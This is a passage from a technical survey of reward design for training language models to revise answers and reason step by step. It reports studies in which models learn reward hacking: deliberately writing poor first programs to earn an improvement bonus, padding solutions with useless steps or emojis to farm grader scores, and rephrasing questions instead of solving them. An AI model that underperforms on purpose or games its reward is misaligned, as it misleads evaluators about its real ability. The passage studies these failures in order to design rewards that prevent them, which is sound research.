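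They settled on $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives a reward of $r_2 - 0.5r_1$, so the weight on the first program is still negative. A model that can reliably fix its mistakes earns 1 by getting the first program wrong and the second right, but only 0.5 by getting both right, so the reward still favours deliberate failure.

In practice, the first programs were good. On MBPP, a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 45.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 54.2% on the second. When Cho and colleagues trained only the second attempt, the scores were 46.4% and 48.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the model had scored 9.0% and 10.2%, although much of this weakness came from earlier training on the answer format. The original model had scored 43.8% on its first attempt with three examples in the prompt.

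Copying may explain why first programs improved despite their negative weight. Suppose that raising the first program's level by a small amount raises the second program's level by $k$ times as much. The reward then changes in proportion to

$$k - (1 - \gamma)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, better first programs increase the reward whenever $k$ is above 0.5. For a model that always copies, $k$ is 1, so the reward encourages good first programs. For a model that can repair any program, $k$ is close to 0, so the model earns more reward if its first program fails. The incentive to fail grows as the model gets better at correcting itself. The small models in these experiments wrote good first programs, but a stronger model trained with the same reward might behave differently.

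These small models did tend to copy. Before training, 93% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong second programs were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues think this is why SCoRe's strong KL penalty failed on their model. When the second program is a copy, a penalty that limits changes to the first also limits changes to the second. The penalty grew until training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. Training did not collapse when they removed the penalty, or when they first taught the model to write second programs that differed from the first. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters eventually collapsed even without the penalty, possibly because an all-or-nothing reward gave it too few successes to learn from.

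Cho and colleagues also compared an all-or-nothing reward with partial credit in CoCoS. They trained on MBPP and also tested on two other sets of Python problems.

| Test set | All-or-nothing, first then second | Partial credit, first then second |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 45.0%, then 51.2% | 45.0%, then 54.2% |
| HumanEval | 24.4%, then 27.4% | 29.3%, then 32.3% |
| ODEX | 23.0%, then 25.7% | 23.0%, then 28.9% |

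Final accuracy was three to five points higher with partial credit. On HumanEval, though, the second attempt added 3.0 points under either reward, so the whole difference there came from better first programs.

Partial credit also penalises a revision that breaks some tests in a program that was already failing others. Models trained with it broke fewer passing tests. On ODEX, the figures were 0.0% with partial credit and 3.9% without it. The second figure is given as around 40% in the paper's discussion, which doesn't match its table. But partial credit did not always lead to more repairs. On HumanEval, 4.7% of tests went from failing to passing with partial credit, compared with 9.6% under the all-or-nothing reward.

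### An improvement bonus that backfired

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out the clearest test of an improvement bonus in *MM-ReCoder*. They trained a model to write a Python program that reproduces a chart from an image. The system runs the program and returns either the resulting image or an error message, and the model then revises its program.

A second attempt can raise the average score by fixing programs that failed to run, without improving any chart the model had already drawn. Qwen3-VL-8B, an existing model, scored 65.1 out of 100 on its first attempt and 66.6 on its second. The share of its programs that ran rose from 74.8% to 85.5%, but when both the first and second programs ran, the second chart scored 1.03 points lower on average. Tang and colleagues therefore measured the change in these cases separately.

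Their own model had 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it learned from 160,000 pairs of charts and programs, then from 7,000 examples of successful revisions. In the comparison of training methods, the levels $R_1$ and $R_2$ depended on how well the chart's type, layout, text and colours matched the original, plus a small reward for correct formatting. When training both attempts, they used the reward

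$$R = R_2 + w\,R_1 + \eta\,\mathbf{1}[R_2 > R_1]$$

The last term adds a bonus of $\eta$ whenever the second program beats the first, however small the difference. The weight $w$ gives credit for the first program. The table shows results on the ChartMimic benchmark, scored out of 100. The last three columns show the average change on charts that both programs drew, the share of charts whose score improved, and the share of second programs that repeated the first.

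| Training | First score | Final score | Change | Improved | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final level only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 0.21 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| With a bonus of 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 10.11 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| With the bonus and half of the first level | 85.0 | 85.5 | −0.03 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 0.72 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then both attempts | 83.7 | 86.0 | 0.55 | 12.1% | 21.6% |
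| The same, with the bonus and half of the first level | 83.7 | 83.5 | −0.03 | 1.8% | 81.1% |

When only the final score was rewarded, nearly half of the second programs were copies of the first. Adding a bonus of 0.1 almost eliminated copying and raised the share of improved charts from 3.4% to 87.5%. But the first score fell by 15 points, and the final score rose by only 0.4. The model had learned to start with a bad program, and only 64.5% of its first programs ran, down from 91.8%.

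The reward encouraged this behaviour because it gave no credit for the quality of the first program. If that program was poor enough, almost any competent second one would earn the bonus. A developer who looked only at the change between attempts would see a 17.6-point gain and might conclude that the model had become excellent at correcting itself.

Larger bonuses didn't help. With a bonus of 0.3, the scores were 73.7 and 83.2. With 0.5, they were 72.5 and 77.7, so the final charts became clearly worse. The model was holding back within a single problem, which differs from holding back across training rounds to keep a later threshold low.

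### Why rewarding the first answer wasn't enough

Adding half of the model's first level to its reward ended the deliberate failures. The first score rose to 85.0, because a very bad first program now reduced the reward by more than the bonus added. If lowering the first level by $d$ doesn't affect the final one, it removes $0.5d$ from the reward and can add a bonus of 0.1, so it can increase the total only when $d$ is below 0.2.

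This leaves room for smaller tricks. A model could deliberately get a colour wrong, lowering its first level by 0.05, and correct it on the second attempt. It would lose 0.025 in reward and gain the 0.1 bonus. Increasing $w$ limits these tricks but can't rule them out, because a small enough flaw always loses less reward than a fixed bonus adds. A bonus proportional to the improvement, $\eta(R_2 - R_1)$, would give the first level a total weight of $w - \eta$. Any $w$ above $\eta$ would then make deliberate flaws lower the total reward, as long as they didn't improve the final program.

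The trained model didn't exploit this opening, but it didn't learn to correct itself either. It improved 2.2% of charts, made another 2.2% worse, and repeated its program more than half the time. Raising $w$ to 0.8 or 1 also left the average change on drawn charts at about zero.

Tang and colleagues attribute the copying to the model's weakness at revision when reinforcement learning began. When both programs drew a chart, the model's revisions lowered the score by an average of 0.54 points, so repeating a working program was safer than changing it. This explanation fits the run without a bonus but may not fully explain the run with one. A loss of 0.54 points lowers the reward by only about 0.005, which a bonus of 0.1 would offset if one revision in 20 improved the chart. The model probably also learned to copy because the algorithm gave both attempts the same credit. A good first program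 followed by a copy earned a high reward, so training made the copying more likely along with the good program.

### Starting from the same first answer

A shared first attempt removes this confusion. The model writes one first program, and the algorithm samples eight revisions of it. Group-relative training compares only those revisions. Since all eight have the same $R_1$, subtracting it from their rewards would change nothing. The model can't earn more by writing a worse first program, because the update leaves that program out.

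Suppose the first program has a level of 0.80. Of eight revisions, five copy it, two fall to 0.75 and one rises to 0.90. The group's average is 0.80, so the copies have an advantage of zero, the two worse programs get −1.15, and the better one gets 2.31. Training reinforces the successful revision and neither reinforces nor discourages the copies. If the eight attempts had started from different programs, a copy of a strong first program could have scored higher than a clever repair of a weak one.

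With this method, the model improved 14.4% of the charts and made 8.4% worse. During training, its notes before each revision grew from about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 600, with roughly 30 proposed changes. They later shrank to under 100 tokens and around four changes, as the model dropped incorrect proposals.

The final score was 82.6, below the 83.9 from training both attempts on the final level alone. Tang and colleagues therefore added a second stage that used that method. This raised the first score to 83.7 and the final score to 86.0, the highest in the comparison, and the model kept most of its ability to revise. Two rounds of the shared method alone reached 84.8, so longer training doesn't explain the whole gain.

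The order of the stages mattered. Training both attempts first and using the shared method second gave a final score of 85.0, but almost no improvement on charts the model had already drawn. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first stage left the model's outputs too uniform for it to find useful revisions later. Bringing back the bonus and the credit for the first program in the second stage was worse still, with the model repeating itself 81.1% of the time.

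Kumar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since they too began by training the second answer separately. But the practical benefit for charts was small and could be noise. The best score, 86.0, was only half a point above that of the model that received the bonus and half its first level, and that model hardly corrected anything.

The finished model also learned from a larger model's judgment of how closely the charts matched. It scored 83.5 on its first attempt, 84.8 on its second and 86.5 on its fourth. A version trained to answer only once scored 84.3, so the second attempt scored half a point higher but took roughly twice as much writing. The improvements were usually real, since Tang and colleagues could easily see them in 76.5% of the charts whose scores had risen.

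### Credit for each attempt

*Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) uses no improvement bonus. After each attempt, a verifier tells the model whether its answer is right. The model keeps trying until it answers correctly or reaches a fixed number of attempts, and the aim is to succeed within that limit.

This removes both problems. Repeating a wrong answer can't help, because the verifier has just rejected it. Failing on purpose can't earn anything extra, because a right first answer already brings the full reward. The drawback is that the model needs a verifier when people use it, whereas SCoRe trains a model to judge its own answers.

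The remaining difficulty is how to share the credit. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds and $p_2$ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed. The chance of success within two attempts is

$$P = p_1 + (1 - p_1)\,p_2$$

A small increase in $p_1$ raises $P$ by $1 - p_2$ times that increase, because the second attempt would have solved some of the newly solved problems anyway. A small increase in $p_2$ raises $P$ by $1 - p_1$ times that increase, because the second attempt happens only when the first fails.

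Standard group-relative training gives every attempt in a run the same credit, so if the first answer is wrong and the second is right, it reinforces both. A simple alternative scores each attempt on its own success, relative to the same-numbered attempt in other runs. This avoids reinforcing wrong first answers, but it puts too much emphasis on early attempts.

For example, if $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, the correct weights are 0.5 for the first attempt and 0.4 for the second. Scoring each attempt separately gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.4, since only 40% of runs reach it. The first attempt then counts 2.5 times as much as the second, instead of 1.25 times.

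The method of Ildiz and colleagues, CAL-GRPO, corrects this by multiplying each attempt's advantage by the estimated chance that all later attempts fail:

$$w_i = \prod_{j=i+1}^{K} (1 - \hat{p}_j)$$

Here $K$ is the maximum number of attempts and $\hat{p}_j$ is the success rate of attempt $j$ among the sampled runs that reach it. In the example, the first attempt's weight becomes $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, as it should. These weights can fall to zero but never below it. When later attempts nearly always succeed, the first attempt gets almost no weight and training does little to improve it, whereas CoCoS can reward making it worse.

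Ildiz and colleagues compared the three ways of giving credit by training a 4-billion-parameter model on MATH and on mazes written as text. With two attempts allowed, CAL-GRPO succeeded most often on MATH, mainly because it was better at correcting a failed first answer. Scoring each attempt separately produced better first answers and needed the fewest attempts, so it may suit a developer who cares more about cost. The MATH results come from one run per method. The researchers ran each method five times on two of the maze sizes, and on the smaller of these all three methods ended up close to perfect.

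The proof that CAL-GRPO gives the correct gradient on average assumes that the chance of giving any particular answer depends on the problem and the number of earlier attempts, but not on what those attempts contained. This is a strong assumption, and it fails when a model learns from its mistakes. A failed first attempt may reveal something that makes the second succeed, and CAL-GRPO gives the first attempt no credit for that.

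One experiment tests such a case by having the model find the shortest path through a chain of numbered states, where one of two states near the end is a hidden trap. A single guess between the two succeeds half the time, and at least one of two independent guesses succeeds 75% of the time. A model that remembers which state it tried can avoid the trap on its second attempt. The success rate stalled at about 75% under all three methods, and CAL-GRPO was the first to get past it. Scoring each attempt separately did worse than giving every attempt in a run the same credit, perhaps because it penalised failed first attempts that had provided useful information.

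## Paying for progress at each step of a solution

Giving every attempt in a run the same credit can reinforce a wrong first answer. Similarly, an outcome reward gives every step in a solution the same credit, so it reinforces bad steps along with good ones when the solution reaches the right answer and discourages both when it fails. A designer can separate good steps from bad ones by rewarding each step for its progress, which is how much it changes the chance that the solution will eventually succeed.

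Let $P_t$ be the chance that a model will finish with a correct answer, given the first $t$ steps. Progress at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

Rewarding progress at each step is a form of improvement reward. The level is the chance of success after the step, and the reference level is the chance just before it. To estimate the chance at a given point in a solution, researchers have a model finish the solution many times from that point and calculate the fraction of answers that are correct. Suppose the chance starts at 0.2 and three steps change it as follows.

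| Point in the solution | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.2 | |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| After step 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| After step 3 | 0.9 | +0.5 |

Step 2 gets a negative reward even if the solution goes on to succeed. If the reward were instead the chance of success after each step, step 2 would get 0.4 despite lowering that chance.

The three changes add up to 0.7. Once the model has written its final answer, the chance is either 1 or 0, so a correct answer adds the last 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 0.9. Total progress over the solution is therefore the outcome minus 0.2, which is the same as an outcome reward with a baseline, but rewarding progress changes how the credit is divided among the steps.

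### Why reward the change

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued for rewarding each step of a solution for the progress it makes. Earlier process reward models often scored a step by the chance of success after it. Setlur and colleagues noted that automatically trained models of this kind had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%.

Beam search builds several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. If it ranks them only by their current chance of success, it can drop one that is improving. Suppose the latest step in one partial solution lowered its chance from 0.60 to 0.55, while the latest step in another raised its chance from 0.30 to 0.50. The first still ranks higher, so a search with room for only a few partial solutions may drop the second. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank partial solutions by a combination of the current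 chance and the latest progress.

Rewarding each step for the chance of success can encourage padding. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the usual objective adds up the rewards for all the steps. A model with a 0.9 chance of success could restate the question and earn another 0.9, whereas a reward for progress would be zero. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on a strong model's chances of success, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

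### Why measure it with another model

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second policy, the prover, which finishes the partial solutions written by the model in training. Each step then gets the credit

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the chance that the model in training succeeds after taking step $a$ from the partial solution $s$, $A^\mu$ is how much that step changes the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ is the weight on progress.

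If the model acted as its own prover, the second term would add nothing new. Progress would be $Q^\pi$ minus the model's chance of success before the step, and subtracting that baseline doesn't change the gradient on average. The second term would therefore only multiply the average gradient from outcome rewards by $1+\alpha$, leaving its direction the same. A weak model's chance of success is also near zero before and after almost every step, so the measured progress would almost always be close to zero.

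A very strong prover has the opposite weakness. It can solve the problem after either a useful or a useless step, so its chance of success hardly changes. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover of intermediate strength, such as one that samples $K$ solutions and submits a correct one if it finds any. If one sample succeeds with probability $p$, this "best-of-$K$" prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table gives the progress measured with this prover for two steps.

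| Chance for one sample, before and after | $K = 1$ | $K = 4$ | $K = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, then 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.30, then 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |

More samples make the useful step stand out on the hard problem, but on the easier one, 32 samples nearly always include a correct solution, so the step seems to make no difference.

The steps that help the prover must also be broadly the ones that help the model. A step that sets up an advanced technique may help a prover that can use the technique but leave the model unable to continue. The prover can add useful information to the training signal, or mislead the model, because the formula credits each step only with its own progress. If the formula also counted all later progress, the prover's chances of success at intermediate steps would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the outcome minus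 a baseline.

### Gains in search and training

Estimating progress from fresh samples at every step would take a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues trained models, called process advantage verifiers, to predict it. They sampled complete solutions from the prover, then sampled more endings from points along each one to estimate the chance of success at each point. It was better to cover more solutions when the sampling budget was small and to sample more endings from each point when it was larger.

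The experiments used the MATH dataset and Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the new verifiers was 8% to 10% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model. It was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient according to the abstract, but the results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. For the smallest model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

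In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward gave the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models over 7% higher test accuracy than the outcome reward alone (over 6% in the abstract). Training also needed only about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The smallest model was the best prover for both, even though the models in training surpassed it within a few updates. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, whereas a progress reward can reinforce a promising start, so the model tries that start again.

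### Progress in long answers

Newer reasoning models write long answers in which they try an approach, check it and perhaps start again. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea of rewarding progress at each step to these models. They split the model's reasoning into episodes, each ending where a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" marks a change of direction.

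To measure the value of the reasoning so far, they stop the model after an episode, tell it that its time is up and have it give its best answer. The same model therefore acts as the prover, but under a different instruction. If $J(c)$ is the chance that an immediate answer is correct after reasoning $c$, the progress bonus for the next episode $z$ is

$$r_{\text{progress}}(z; c) = J(c, z) - J(c)$$

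An episode can earn this bonus without containing a better answer. Ruling out a bad approach may be enough if it makes the model's next guess more likely to be right.

They first used forced answers to examine a 32-billion-parameter model derived from *DeepSeek-R1*. Accuracy rose with each episode in solutions of 6 to 10 episodes, but in solutions of 41 to 45, further episodes often brought no improvement and sometimes made the answer worse. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers did better with the same amount of compute. An outcome reward does little to discourage fruitless episodes, since a correct answer receives a reward of 1 no matter how many of them come before it.

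Their training method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds the progress bonus to the outcome reward. In one version, the model reasons for a random number of episodes and stops. From there, it answers immediately in half of the new samples and continues reasoning in the other half, and the algorithm compares all of these samples as one group. Suppose one of four immediate answers is correct, and three of four answers given after further reasoning are correct. The group's average is 0.5, so continuing has an average advantage of 0.25 before any rescaling, and answering immediately has −0.25. If further reasoning didn't change accuracy, neither choice would have an average advantage.

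Another version fine-tunes the model on shortened solutions instead of using a policy gradient. It samples 20 immediate answers after each episode, cuts the reasoning where total progress is greatest, and keeps the shortened solutions that lead to a correct answer. Total progress is the sum of the changes in the chance that an immediate answer is right, so it is greatest where that chance is highest.

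The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the first version. Both models have 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Outcome reward | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 50.8% | not tested |
| MRT | 55.9% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues describe MRT's improvement as two to three times that from an outcome reward, though the difference was about one point in each case. They point out that earlier training had already improved both models, which left less room for gains.

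The effect on token use was larger. The MRT model matched the accuracy of the untrained R1-Distill model with about a fifth of the tokens on AIME 2024 and a quarter on MATH-500. It used tokens 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficiently as the model trained on outcomes. These figures come from majority votes over several solutions, so they don't show that each answer shrank by as much. In the DeepScaleR runs, answers stayed at around 5,000 tokens under both rewards and were only slightly shorter with MRT. The length penalty shortened them more but reduced accuracy. MRT also takes more compute to train, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal total compute.

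### Gains in the probability of the right answer

When the correct answer is known, researchers can measure a step's progress by comparing the probability a language model assigns to that answer before and after the step. This takes less compute than sampling complete solutions.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, used this method, called IGPO, for agents that search the web over several turns. For a correct answer with $L$ tokens, the level after turn $t$ is

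$$g_t = (q_1\,q_2 \cdots q_L)^{1/L}$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability that the model, after $t$ turns, gives to token $j$ of the correct answer, given the earlier tokens of that answer. The level $g_t$ is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so long answers don't score low just for their length. Each search turn receives $g_t - g_{t-1}$, so the reference level is the model's own probability one turn earlier. The final turn receives the usual outcome reward, which is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, or a penalty if the answer is badly formatted. A search that finds the right page can receive a reward even if every answer in the group is wrong, so far fewer groups provide no signal.

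Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than with outcome rewards, especially for smaller models. However, their method partly undoes the telescoping because it rescales each turn's reward before adding them up. It subtracts the average reward of all turns in the group and divides by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.2, a turn that finds nothing contributes −0.5, which discourages useless searches. But if most answers in a group earn the format penalty, the average can be negative, and a useless search then contributes a positive amount.

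Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, brought a similar reward into pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Before predicting the next token, the model writes a short thought. The reward is

$$r = \log \frac{p_{\text{thought}}}{p_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{thought}}$ is the probability of the actual next token after the thought, and $p_{\text{plain}}$ is its probability without the thought. If these are 0.5 and 0.2, the reward is $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92. The text provides the correct token, so the method needs no verifier.

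The reference level comes from a copy of the model that predicts without thinking. After each update, each parameter in the copy becomes a weighted average of its old value (99.9%) and the current model's value (0.1%). Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain that a frozen copy would fall too far behind, while a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

Their own formulas cast doubt on this explanation. The algorithm samples several thoughts at the same point in the text and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. All of these thoughts have the same reference level, so it cancels, and the updates depend only on how the thoughts compare with each other. A thought that raises the probability to 0.5 earns 0.22 more reward than one that raises it to 0.4, whatever the copy predicts. By these formulas, a frozen copy would train the model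 in exactly the same way, and the reference level only shows whether thinking helps at all.

On eight mathematics and science benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0% after this training, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. Most of the difference was in science (39.7% versus 32.0%), with little in mathematics (31.7% versus 30.8%). After both models received the same further training, the overall averages were 42.5% and 39.9%.

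*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another reference level for agents that ask users to clarify vague requests. It compares the agent's likely next actions after seeing the user's reply with those when the reply is hidden. A question earns more reward if the reply changes what the agent does. A misleading reply could also change the agent's actions, which is one reason to combine this reward with one based on the task's outcome.

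| Method | Level | Reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | Prover's chance of success after a step | The same chance before the step |
| Qu and colleagues | Chance that an immediate answer is right after an episode | The same chance before the episode |
| Wang and colleagues | Probability of the correct answer after a turn | The same probability one turn earlier |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Log-probability of the next token after a thought | A lagged copy's prediction without a thought |

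A rising probability doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) examined 3,972 recorded attempts by an agent that read evidence over several turns. Attempts with a correct answer gained an average of 4.06 on the paper's own scale, compared with 2.10 for those with a completely wrong answer and 2.97 for those with a badly formatted one. An agent may find good evidence and then misuse it. The higher gains in correct attempts may also partly reflect easier questions, as the paper acknowledges. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, considers IGPO's main limitation to be its need for a reliable estimate of success at every turn.

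### When a learned grader supplies the score

A learned process reward model can be wrong about entire kinds of step, whereas estimates from real completions are tied to correct answers. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for the correct final answer plus a process reward model's score for every step. The trained model learned to write many short, useless steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and one such solution earned a total of 146.42.

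The labelling method for the grader's training data may have contributed. Another model sampled eight endings after each step of a solution, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. If each ending has a 30% chance of success, the step counts as correct 94% of the time. The label therefore shows whether the problem is still solvable after that step, so a step that only repeats the previous one can count as correct.

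Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $s_k$ and removes anything positive:

$$r_k^{\text{Clip}} = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k^{\text{Delta}} = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

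The last step gets no reward from the grader because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. In the example below, step 3 repeats step 2, step 4 contains a mistake, and $\eta$ is 0.7. The last column applies Clip first, then Delta.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (repeats step 2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
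| 4 (mistake) | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

With plain scores, every further repetition of step 2 would add 0.8 to the total. With Clip, it would add nothing. With Delta, the total would stay at 0.9 because every score except the first cancels.

Delta looks like a progress reward but works in the opposite direction, giving step 3 a reward of 0.4 because the next step is worse. This makes sense only because the algorithm credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step on. From step 3, the Delta rewards are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.8, step 3's own score. Delta thus credits each step before the last with its own score and not the scores of later steps. With both remedies, the totals from each step on are 0, 0, 0, −0.3 and 0, so only the mistake is penalised.

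The table gives accuracy on MATH. The first column of results is for answers generated by always choosing the most probable token, and the second is for randomly sampled answers.

| Reward | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
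| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The remedies prevented the collapse but added little to the verifier's gains. Gao and colleagues compared the combined version with the correct-answer reward on six models. Accuracy on the most probable answers changed by −0.4 to 0.9 points, and accuracy on sampled answers rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Differencing limits how often a model can collect the same reward, but it doesn't make the grader more accurate. With Delta, the grader's total contribution is the score of the first step, so a model can raise it with a safe opening. In the solution that earned 146.42, a first step about understanding the pattern scored 0.98. Ordinary progress rewards have a similar weakness in later scores. If a grader raises its estimate from 0.4 to 0.9 because of a neat but false argument, the step earns 0.5, because subtraction cancels an error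 only if it is the same before and after the step. The model can't collect that reward again by repeating the argument, but earning it once is enough for training to make the model more likely to use the argument.

### Combining step scores with a verifier

More recent research has tried to limit the grader's influence. Setlur and colleagues and Qu and colleagues take the simplest approach, which is to add the step reward to the outcome reward with a fixed weight. Kong and colleagues adjust the balance between information gain and task outcome according to how much the rewards vary. *CIGPO* suggests that future versions should withhold the information-gain reward from badly formatted attempts.

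The gate that Agrawal and colleagues use, which brings in the process reward model only when every answer in a group fails, gives the verifier priority. Within such a group, their full method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones:

$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the grader's score for step $k$ and $S$ is the number of steps. The method then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

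Removing the gate lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.6% to 34.0% on MATH-500, and from 27.7% to 7.2% on AMC, another set of competition problems. Keeping the gate but crediting each step only with its own score lowered accuracy less, to 38.4% and 21.7%. Agrawal and colleagues claim relative improvements over GRPO that average about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one across six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

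They also prove that their step credits don't change if the grader adds the same amount to every sum for a prompt or multiplies them all by the same positive factor. A style that raises every sum equally therefore earns no extra credit, but padding still can. Suppose every step scores 0.8, and the model gives two failed answers, one with two steps and one that repeats those steps to make four. The sums from each step onward are 1.6 and 0.8 for the short answer, and 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 for the padded one. The average of all six is 1.73, so before rescaling, the second step gets −0.93 in the short answer and +0.67 in the padded one, and training favours continuing over stopping. The gate prevents this only once the model finds a correct answer, which may never happen on the hardest problems.

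## Thresholds that rise with the model's own performance

A moving threshold rewards a whole solution only if it beats most of the model's own recent solutions, whereas a progress reward compares each step of a solution with the step before it. The threshold rises as the model improves, so the task stays hard enough for the model to keep learning from it.

### How Ranked Reward works

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea of a rising threshold from two-player games. A program that learns chess by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it neither wins nor loses every game. A single-player puzzle has no opponent, so Ranked Reward compares the player's score with its own recent scores instead.

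Their puzzle was bin packing, in which an agent places rectangles or boxes one at a time and tries to fit them into the smallest possible bin. In two dimensions, the score is the width plus height of an ideal square, divided by the width plus height of the bin the agent needed, so a perfect packing scores 1. If the items would exactly fill a 10 by 10 square and the agent needs a 10 by 12 bin, the score is 20/22, or about 0.91.

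After each game, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the score to a buffer that holds the last 250 scores.
2. It sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the buffer, such as the 75th.
3. It gives a reward of 1 if the score is above the threshold and −1 if it is below.
4. If the score equals the threshold, it picks 1 or −1 at random, except that a perfect score always earns 1.

The table shows how this works with a buffer of ten scores at three points in training. The threshold at the 75th percentile is the eighth-lowest score.

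| Last ten scores, in order | Threshold | Reward for 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 or −1 at random |
| 0.82, 0.84, 0.85, 0.87, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.92 | −1 |

The same packing earns the full reward early in training and the full penalty later. In each row, two scores beat the threshold and one ties it, so on average 2.5 of the ten games count as wins.

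The random tie-break matters once the model gets the same score in most games. Suppose it scores 0.90 in nine games out of ten and 0.95 in the other, which puts the threshold at 0.90. If ties earned 1, every game would earn the same reward and training would not favor 0.95. With the random rule, 0.90 earns zero on average and 0.95 earns 1.

### The bin-packing results

Laterre and colleagues combined this reward with a neural network and a tree search, which explores possible placements before choosing one. They compared thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles with an unranked version that learned from the score itself. In training on problems with ten items, all three ranked versions learned faster and reached higher scores than the unranked one, and the 75th percentile did best.

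They then tested the trained networks without the search, on problems with 10 to 50 items. The table gives the average scores for the smallest and largest problems.

| Reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
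| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, every ranked version still did much better than the unranked one. In two dimensions, the 75th percentile did slightly worse at every size than no ranking, even though it had done best in training. The 50th percentile was the best or joint best choice on all the larger problems.

Laterre and colleagues explain the differences by how many games earn a positive reward. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, half of them do, including many mediocre ones, so training is slow to single out the best packings. With the threshold at the 90th, only one game in ten does, and early in training the model gets few positive rewards even when it plays well above its usual level.

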